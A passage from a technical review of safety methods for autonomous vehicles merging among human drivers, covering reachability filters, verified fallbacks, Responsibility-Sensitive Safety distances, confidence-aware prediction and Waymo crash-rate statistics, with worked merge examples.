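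Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting how partners reason instead of how much they remember. A driver might adapt only when doing so works better than a simpler habit, or might reason only a few levels deep about what the vehicle expects. Either restriction could exclude the partners in the proof and still allow drivers who learn, but they leave finding algorithms with regret guarantees for such drivers to future work.

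## Safety layers that do not depend on the learned model

A guarantee that allows for drivers' reactions needs a limit on how strongly they react, and that limit is hard to measure safely on the road. Other designs still use the learned human model to choose an efficient manoeuvre, but a separate layer checks the vehicle's actions against stated limits on what people can physically do, or on what traffic rules allow them to do. A wrong prediction can then make the vehicle slow or hesitant, but the safety argument holds as long as people stay within those limits.

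### Reachable sets and safety filters

A reachable set contains every state that a road user could reach within a given time under stated limits. If the human driver in the merge can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², after 4 seconds they could be 24 metres further ahead than if they had kept a constant speed. The set covers the whole 15-metre gap, so a planner that has to avoid it cannot merge ahead of the driver.

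In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) consider this approach too cautious for close encounters because it ignores the ego vehicle's ability to react. If the driver accelerated, the ego vehicle would detect it and could speed up too. They therefore work backwards from collisions to find every state in which a driver could force one, whatever the ego vehicle did.

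Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance between the cars in state $x$, and let $D_k(x)$ be the smallest distance that would occur within $k$ steps if the driver tried to cause a collision and the ego vehicle did its best to avoid one. Starting from $D_0 = \ell$, the calculation adds one step at a time:

$$D_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u_A}\min_{u_H} D_k(x')\Big\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A state is unsafe if $D$ is zero or less. Suppose that the ego vehicle can accelerate at only 2 m/s² and neither car steers. For a gap of $g$ metres and a driver approaching $w$ m/s faster than the ego vehicle, the worst-case distance over 4 seconds is

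$$D = g - 4w - 8$$

At the start of the merge, $D$ is 7 metres, so merging ahead is safe for 4 seconds. $D$ would be zero if the driver were approaching 1.75 m/s faster. Over 6 seconds the driver could gain 18 metres, and the same merge would be unsafe. Leung and colleagues avoid this dependence on the horizon by assuming that both cars have the same limits on power, steering and grip, so the unsafe set eventually stops growing.

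A safety filter overrides the planner when the planned action could lead to an unavoidable collision. Their filter does nothing until $D$ falls to a small threshold. It then permits only actions that would keep $D$ from falling further even if the human driver did the worst thing possible, and the controller picks the permitted action that best follows the plan. Computing $D$ for seven state variables on a grid of about 10 million points took 70 hours, but on the road the car only had to look up the result. It could therefore check its actions 100 times a second, while the planner updated the plan about three times a second.

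### Experiments with a full-size car

Leung and colleagues tested the filter on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it. For safety, the other car was either a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick or a tenth-scale radio-controlled car. Its driver deliberately swerved towards the test car. Average speeds were about 8 m/s with the virtual car and 4 m/s with the radio-controlled one.

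A controller that only followed the plan did not react to the swerve. Another, which switched to the strongest evasive action, swerved far out of its lane. The filter reacted less violently, and scored almost as well on safety as the switching controller and almost as well on comfort as the plan-following one. In a simulation where the other car curved into the controlled car's lane, a controller that predicted the other car would hold its speed and heading collided with it, but the filter avoided the collision.

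The worst-case distance nevertheless fell below zero in all the experiments, which should be impossible in theory. In one case it dropped from about 0.5 metres to −0.3 metres within a few tenths of a second, so a driver intent on a collision could have caused one. Leung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model of their own car, which assumed that the steering angle could change instantly. Moving from one steering limit to the other takes about 2 seconds.

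A threshold above 0.5 metres might have given the steering time to catch up, but it would have prevented the cars from swapping lanes even when the other driver cooperated. The controller could also violate the filter's constraint and incur a penalty, so that it always had a solution. The filter does not need an accurate human model, but its guarantee still needs an accurate model of the ego vehicle.

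### Legal behaviour and a verified fallback

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, points out that a car could never safely pass an oncoming one on a two-lane road if it had to allow for every physically possible movement. Koschi's set-based prediction instead covers all movements that traffic rules permit, including emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not driving at 120 km/h in a town. It also accounts for possible unseen road users wherever the view is blocked.

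If the speed limit in the merge is 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, a driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² up to the limit and then holds it gains 8 metres instead of 24 metres in 4 seconds. The predicted set now leaves 7 metres of the gap free.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) uses such predictions to guarantee "legal safety", which means that the vehicle never causes an accident provided that everyone else follows the rules. Before the vehicle carries out the next part of its plan, the safety layer looks for a fallback manoeuvre that begins where that part ends. The fallback must avoid every position that others could legally occupy and end in a state that the vehicle can keep safe indefinitely, such as following another car at a safe distance.

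If the layer finds a fallback, the vehicle continues with its plan. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the previous cycle. A vehicle that starts with a verified manoeuvre therefore always has one, whereas Lindemann and colleagues had to assume that their conformal planner would find a valid plan at every step. In the merge, the fallback might be to brake and stay on the slip road. The ego vehicle may move over only when the layer has found a fallback that is safe for any legal action by the driver behind.

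Koschi's method stops assuming that a road user will follow a rule once they have broken it, but that may be too late to avoid a collision. Suppose the driver in the merge accelerates at 3 m/s² and keeps accelerating past the speed limit. The ego vehicle cannot observe the violation for about 0.7 seconds, and by then the gap is 14.2 metres and the driver is going 2.2 m/s faster than the ego vehicle. By the formula for $D$, an ego vehicle that can only accelerate would need a gap of almost 17 metres to be safe for another 4 seconds. The driver would be to blame for the collision, so it would not violate legal safety.

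Pek and colleagues demonstrated the layer on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) covers a left turn at an intersection, lane changes in dense traffic and jaywalking pedestrians. The vehicle followed only safe trajectories, even when its ordinary planner ignored other road users. Pek also reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series, some with simulated cars and pedestrians.

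Pek found that the layer did not make the car excessively cautious in tests with recorded traffic, but recorded drivers cannot respond to the car. People who tried an adaptive cruise control with the layer reported feeling safer and more comfortable.

### A following distance derived from assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) reduces the safety layer to a few formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS interprets the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

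Consider a car following another at speed $v_r$, while the car in front travels at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\max}$. It stops after $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ metres. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. It travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ metres before braking, when its speed is $v_r + a\rho$. The rear car's longer stopping distance has to fit into the initial gap, which gives

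$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Comparing stopping distances is enough because, once the rear car is the faster of the two, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The rear car needs 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres to stop. The required gap depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake:

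| Hardest braking by the front car | Its stopping distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 32.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 40.4 m |
| Stops instantly | 0 m | 65.4 m |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has to respond within the limits used in the formula until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous period starts at the minimum safe gap and ends without a collision, so the rear car never hits the one in front, however long the journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this argument in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proving that no collisions occur along the lane.

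The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than assumed. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 32 metres and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows, it hits the stopped car at about 8 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² would prevent the collision, so using full braking power gives the ego vehicle some protection against a wrong assumption.

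RSS also uses these limits to assign blame. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle hits it, the front driver is at fault under an assumed limit of 6 m/s², even if a child had run into the road. Under a limit of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle is at fault for following too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a car surrounded by others can't rule out every collision, and they promise only that it will not cause one. They also prove that if all cars on a road with parallel lanes respond as RSS requires, there are no collisions.

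RSS requires a minimum sideways distance between cars side by side in the same way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so each has to respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. For example, a car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting but does not have to brake.

After a merge, the human driver is the rear car, and the formula gives the gap this driver needs. With a response time of 1 second, a braking limit of 8 m/s² and the other values above, the gap has to be 56.5 metres, so 15 metres is much too short by this measure. The European rule on merging would not forbid the manoeuvre, because the cars travel at the same speed and the rule does not assume that the ego vehicle will brake hard immediately afterwards.

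### The standard on assumptions about other road users

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the limits, since the limits define what a driver may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE (2022) covers part of this in IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in April 2022 and still active. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers have to consider about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour.

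In a May 2026 status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. A companion guide from April 2025, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and validate values for the assumptions. IEEE excludes prediction and perception errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still choose a braking limit that some drivers exceed.

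### Widening predictions when the human model fails

Some planners narrow the worst case while a driver behaves as expected and widen it when the driver does not. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with a number $\beta$ that measures how well the human model explains a person's recent actions:

$$P(u_H \mid x, \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_H(x,u_H)\big)$$

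Here $Q_H$ is how good the model estimates each action to be for the person. A high $\beta$ concentrates the prediction on the best actions, while $\beta = 0$ makes all actions equally likely. The planner updates its belief about $\beta$ by Bayes' rule after each observation, as it would for a driver characteristic. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small drone flying near a walking person.

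Suppose the model expects the driver in the merge to yield, and $\beta$ has two possible values. If the model is reliable, it gives acceleration a probability of 5 per cent. If it is unreliable, yielding and accelerating are equally likely. Each observation of the driver accelerating then divides the odds that the model is reliable by 10. A planner that starts out 99 per cent confident in the model would change its prediction as follows:

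| Observations of acceleration | Confidence in the model | Predicted chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 5% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 9% | 46% |

If the vehicle needs half a second per observation to tell whether the driver is accelerating, three observations take 1.5 seconds. In that time, a driver accelerating at 3 m/s² reduces the gap to 11.6 metres and ends up approaching 4.5 m/s faster than at the start. Under the formula for $D$, an ego vehicle that can only accelerate would then need a gap of 26 metres to be safe for the next 4 seconds. The prediction is now cautious enough, but the vehicle may no longer be able to avoid a collision.

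A long period of predictable driving lengthens the delay. After 40 observations of yielding, a planner that began with even odds needs 12 observations of acceleration before its confidence falls below one half. Assuming that $\beta$ can change at any step limits this build-up of confidence, but it also widens the predictions for drivers who behave as expected.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to reachable sets. The vehicle estimates how closely a driver follows a game-theoretic model of the encounter, and its worst-case calculation leaves out actions that are implausible under that model. On recorded traffic, the method was less cautious than standard worst-case methods.

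However, safety then depends on the human model again. Until the vehicle notices that a driver has stopped following the model, the calculation may exclude what that driver is doing. Muthali and colleagues also object that assumptions about how rational a person is can be inadequate when behaviour is noisy or when the person could plausibly take several different actions.

### Caution in dense traffic

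The usual objection to worst-case layers is that they make a vehicle too cautious for dense traffic, where it may get stuck at the end of a slip road. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, compared with 3,600 with gaps of 15 metres. Human drivers may also keep moving into the longer gaps, forcing the vehicle to drop back each time.

RSS is less restrictive in slow traffic. At 5 m/s, the same assumptions require a gap of only 5.7 metres. The objection therefore applies mainly to dense, fast traffic, which vehicles often meet when joining a motorway.

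Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this problem when they designed RSS. They reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car following it would block traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, also describes agile driving as a goal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving but permitting them to drive assertively. But that permission helps little in the merge if the assumed limits require a gap of 56.5 metres.

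Another response is to guarantee safety over a shorter period. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that a method like RSS can guarantee that a vehicle will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds, while still allowing traffic to flow normally. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, a driver accelerating at 3 m/s² gains only 6 metres on it in 2 seconds, so a 15-metre gap is enough for that period. But the driver is then 9 metres away and 6 m/s faster, which leaves 1.5 seconds before a collision at that closing speed. The ego vehicle therefore also needs a verified fallback for when the guarantee ends.

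Pek's tests on recorded traffic are the most direct evidence that a safety layer need not make a vehicle overcautious, but they concern legal safety, which considers only the worst case of legal behaviour. Leung and colleagues concede that absolute safety may be unrealistic on a crowded road. Where no action is safe against every driver, they suggest penalising each action according to its worst-case outcome. If the penalty reflected the severity of a collision, the vehicle would choose a glancing, low-speed collision over a direct, high-speed one.

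### Counting interventions as regret

An unnecessary intervention costs performance, and regret can measure how much. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, show how in a study of robots and other systems that learn by trial and error. It is not about driving. Their agent starts with a cautious fallback policy and learns a better one without exceeding a safety budget $d$ on its expected total cost. It takes the action proposed by the learned policy only if

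$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted safety cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes this action and then follows the fallback. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

The agent improves its policy in simulation. Whenever the fallback would take over, the simulated run ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid interventions where a better safe policy exists. Wendl and colleagues prove an upper bound on cumulative regret relative to the best policy that stays within the budget. They also prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget throughout learning.

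In the merge, if an intervention makes the ego vehicle join behind a driver who would have yielded, the vehicle earns 84 instead of 90. If this happens in one merge in ten, it adds 0.6 to the average regret, as much as planner A's misjudgements added in the earlier example. If an intervention stops the vehicle from merging ahead of an accelerating driver, the vehicle earns 84 instead of 78, and the intervention adds no regret.

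Unlike the layers that rely on stated limits, this method uses a learned model to decide when the fallback should take over. The guarantee holds only if the model's error estimates are reliable and the fallback is safe under every model the agent considers plausible. In traffic, those models would have to include how people respond to the vehicle.

The comparator must also satisfy the safety budget, so regret does not include the performance lost by imposing that budget. If a rule required 56.5 metres for every merge, the best permitted policy would also join behind when the gap is 15 metres. The ego vehicle would have zero regret in that case, even if every driver would have yielded.

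## What tests show about prediction errors and failure rates

Many of the guarantees described so far become stronger as the human model's errors shrink. Developers usually measure the model's accuracy by average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions in recorded traffic. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported a large gap between this measure and how well a vehicle drives when it uses the model. One reason is that recorded drivers can't respond to the autonomous vehicle. The paper also found a trade-off between accuracy and computing time.

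### Scenes in which a wrong prediction mattered

Nakamura and colleagues tested hindsight regret on an MPC planner with a conditioned human model, in 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. Let $R(a)$ be the reward that candidate plan $a$ would have earned in hindsight. The likelihood version of regret compares the best candidate with the plan $\hat a$ that the vehicle carried out:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a')}}, \qquad \text{regret} = \max_a P(a) - P(\hat a)$$

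The regret score for each step ranges from 0 to 1. It also works for planners that have no reward function but can assign likelihoods to plans. In a test with a small wheeled robot and a pedestrian, regret was 0.31 when a wrong prediction led to a collision and 0.05 when a wrong prediction made no difference.

A drawback of computing regret from likelihoods is that regret can be lower when a collision was easier to avoid, because equally good plans share the probability. If there were 100 equally good plans and the vehicle instead chose one that ended in a collision, regret would be at most 0.01. With only two good plans, it could be 0.5.

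Nakamura and colleagues then picked the 20 worst of the 96 scenes by each measure. Only seven scenes were among the worst by both displacement error and regret. Two random selections of 20 would share about four, so displacement error was hardly better than chance at finding the scenes with high regret. In one scene, displacement error was high because the model kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes. The reward and likelihood versions of regret had 19 of their 20 worst scenes in common.

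To see whether such scenes are useful for training, they held out 20 of the 96 and retrained the human model on different selections from the other 76. Retraining on the 20 scenes with the highest regret used 23 per cent of the data by their count, although 20 of 76 is 26 per cent. The table shows displacement error on recorded paths and the cost of collisions when the planner drove with each model:

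| Retrained on | Error, high-regret scenes | Collision cost, high-regret scenes | Error, other scenes | Collision cost, other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.639 | 10.8 | 0.610 | 0.41 |
| 20 lowest-regret scenes | 0.386 | 7.5 | 0.386 | 0.67 |
| 20 random scenes | 0.366 | 7.2 | 0.382 | 0.50 |
| 20 highest-regret scenes | 0.333 | 3.8 | 0.366 | 0.40 |
| All 76 scenes | 0.326 | 1.2 | 0.340 | 0.49 |

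In the high-regret scenes, the more accurate models also had lower collision costs, but larger gains in accuracy did not reliably bring larger reductions in cost. Training on all 76 scenes instead of the 20 worst reduced the error by only 2 per cent but cut the collision cost by two thirds. In the other scenes, retraining reduced the error by more than a third but did not lower the collision cost, probably because there were few collisions to prevent.

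Retraining on the highest-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random scenes. Average regret fell from 0.034 to 0.016 in both cases, so regret was more useful for choosing training scenes than for measuring the resulting gain in safety. The evidence is thin because only three of the held-out scenes had high regret and all the other drivers were simulated.

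### Correcting a prediction inside a driving model

Some newer driving models go straight from observations to actions, with no separate model of human drivers whose predictions a developer could check. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for predictions inside such networks. They studied a model that imitates recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and the traffic model SMART. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to read from each network's internal activity which of 64 squares around the ego vehicle, each 12.5 metres wide, another car would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later.

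In simulated runs that ended in a collision, the imitation model's signal for the area close to the ego vehicle became strong only in the last second (10 steps). A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 1.25 seconds to stop. The model trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, though this result is based on few collisions. The analysis left out runs without a collision, including any in which the model detected a danger in time.

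The researchers also removed every other vehicle from the scene. The models then left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have been easier. They had apparently come to rely on the presence of other cars in ways unrelated to avoiding them.

Jeon and colleagues tested whether predictions affect plans by changing each network's internal activity so that its prediction for another car became correct. They then used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's plan. The plan recovered in 8 of 16 cases for the imitation model, 5 of 5 for the model trained by trial and error, and 7 of 13 for SMART. In some of the other cases, the corrected prediction made the plan turn the wrong way.

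When the researchers instead moved another car's predicted path into the ego vehicle's way, the plan adapted in 93 of 147 cases across the three models. This is good evidence that the networks use their predictions when they plan, but weaker evidence that better predictions would prevent collisions, because the researchers read the plans from inside the network and never had the vehicle drive them. Some plans also stayed roughly right despite wrong predictions.

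### The largest error among the candidate plans

A theorem in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) helps explain why average accuracy can be a poor guide. The paper studies planners that use a world model, a network that predicts how the planner's surroundings will change. The theorem applies to any planner, in driving or elsewhere, that scores a set of candidate plans and picks the best.

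Let $V(u)$ be the true value of plan $u$ and $\hat V(u)$ the value the model predicts. If $\hat u$ is the plan with the highest predicted value and $u^*$ the one with the highest true value, then

$$V(u^*) - V(\hat u) \le 2\max_u \big|\hat V(u) - V(u)\big|$$

The factor of 2 accounts for two errors, one in the estimated value of the best plan and one in the estimated value of the chosen plan, as in the earlier bounds for planning with a learned model.

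Suppose the driver in the merge will accelerate, so joining behind is worth 84 and merging ahead is worth 78. The planner compares 1,200 plans, and the model's estimates are correct for all of them except one plan to merge ahead, which is estimated at 90. The average error is 12/1,200 = 0.01, but the planner picks that plan and loses 84 − 78 = 6. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is 24.

The paper's abstract goes further and incorrectly states that the loss is at most twice the error at the chosen plan. If the model correctly values merging ahead at 78 but values joining behind at 70 instead of its true 84, the planner merges ahead and the vehicle loses 6, even though the error at the chosen plan is zero.

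A low average error on recorded traffic does not rule out large errors, because a planner also considers plans that no recorded driver tried. You et al. conclude that the correlation between average error and success tends to zero, but this doesn't follow, because a model that is accurate on recordings may also tend to be accurate elsewhere.

The experiments used two simulated tasks, finding a way between rooms and pushing an object. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for error on held-out data and 0.62 for a score that measured accuracy in the situations the planner's candidates would reach. But the results table lists only 12 runs, so the near-zero figure could easily occur even if the true correlation were 0.5. In the pushing task, three models with nearly the same error on held-out data succeeded in 78, 84 and 92 per cent of attempts, so small differences in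 error, at least, are a poor guide to which model to use. Choosing models by the score with the 0.62 correlation did not improve on choosing them by their measured success.

### Crash rates on real roads

None of these experiments shows how often a vehicle would crash in traffic. The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several US cities by June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and official mileage figures. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that people do not report to the police.

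Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), although the mileage again came from Waymo. Companies have had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often leave much larger crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, gives the resulting rates, which appear in the last row of this table:

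| Vehicles in crashes per million miles | Driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

These rates count vehicles, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. In the United States in 2022, 3.3 vehicles were in police-reported crashes per million miles. Counting each collision once gives 1.9, and comparing a driverless fleet's vehicle rate with that figure would make the fleet look worse than it is.

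The Waymo fleet's injury rate has stayed below the human rate as its mileage has grown. In a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, 85 per cent below the human rate. The figure later rose to 0.67, but the earlier one was based on only about three crashes, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the vehicles became more dangerous.

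The human benchmark is harder to establish. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco 35 per cent below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive, which tend to be dense and risky, while IIHS uses the whole urban area. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent above the human rate, but the sample was small.

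Waymo also sorts crashes by type, as does the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The category closest to a failed merge is a sideways collision between vehicles. Waymo's cars had 12 of these with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 68 over the same distance. But the comparison excludes freeways, so it is weak evidence about joining a motorway at 20 m/s.

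Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, from 169 to 88, and account for about half of the fleet's injury crashes. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. A car that brakes because it mispredicted what someone would do may be hit from behind, though the published rates cannot show how often this happens.

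### From a limit per encounter to a rate per mile

The experiments on chance constraints and conformal prediction often set a failure limit of 5 per cent. To compare this with road data, suppose the ego vehicle has one encounter per mile in which a wrong prediction could matter. The permitted number of failures per million miles is then the limit multiplied by a million:

| Limit per encounter | One encounter per mile | One encounter every ten miles |
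|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.1 |

Human drivers have about four crashes per million miles that are serious enough to report. If a car has one encounter per mile, a 5 per cent limit permits more than 12,000 times as many failures. For the limit alone to guarantee the human rate, it would have to be about four in a million.

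The vehicle may crash less often than the limit allows, because the limit is an upper bound and a "failure" is rarely a crash. In many of the guarantees, a failure means a driver left the predicted region or the gap fell below a chosen distance. The vehicle can still replan, and the other driver can brake.

If predictions fail in 1 per cent of encounters, the ego vehicle fails to recover in 1 per cent of those cases, and the other driver then fails to avoid the collision 1 per cent of the time, there will be one crash per million encounters. But a driver who isn't looking may both cause the wrong prediction and fail to brake. If half of the drivers in these cases fail to react, the rate rises to 50 crashes per million encounters, or 12 times the human rate at one encounter per mile. Of the three probabilities, the theorems limit only the probability that a prediction fails.

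### How many clean runs a claim needs

A developer can also estimate the failure rate by testing. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 500 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as just under 0.6 per cent. At one encounter per mile, that would be about 6,000 failures per million miles. One failure in the 500 runs would raise the upper limit to about 0.95 per cent.

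| Claim | Clean trials or miles needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% per encounter | About 60 encounters |
| Below 1% per encounter | About 300 encounters |
| Below the human rate of reportable crashes (4.06 per million miles) | 740,000 miles |
| Below the human rate of serious-injury crashes (0.21 per million miles) | 14 million miles |

Comparing two planners takes more runs than one might expect from these limits. If one planner collides in 1 per cent of encounters and another in 0.5 per cent, a developer needs about 4,700 runs with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most of the simulation studies of planners used far fewer runs.

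The trials must also be independent and resemble real traffic. Even a million simulated merges give no evidence about kinds of drivers the simulator leaves out. Many crash-free miles on the road are weak evidence that a vehicle merges safely if it rarely merged during them.

Even Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically useful comparison of fatal crashes, according to the company. Confirming the European Union's indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour by this method would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour.

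### What fleet data and theorems can each establish

Waymo's published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. At 95 per cent confidence, the fleet's true rate of such crashes is below 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. No theorem about prediction errors could establish this, because crashes also result from faulty sensors, software bugs and situations that nobody thought to model. The crash rate includes the effects of all of these, as well as of how real drivers react to the vehicle.

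Waymo's crash data apply to the roads and software that produced them. The company pools data from all its software releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare. A release that drove 10 million miles would have about seven injury crashes at the fleet's average rate. A release that was 50 per cent more dangerous would have about ten, but one of average safety would have ten or more about one time in seven. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a release is safe enough to carry passengers.

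A theorem can cover a new planner before it has been driven, including in situations too rare to test. For example, the proof that a car keeping the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance never hits the car in front holds for any number of journeys, if its assumptions are true. But the proof cannot show how often drivers brake harder than the assumed limit.

A fleet can measure how often the car in front brakes harder than the proof assumes. If its cars followed others for 100 million miles and this never happened, the rate would be below 0.03 per million miles at 95 per cent confidence. The ego vehicle would hit the car in front no more often than that, as long as it responds and brakes as the proof requires. Because the measurement concerns other drivers, it could remain useful after a software update, unless the new software changes how those drivers behave.
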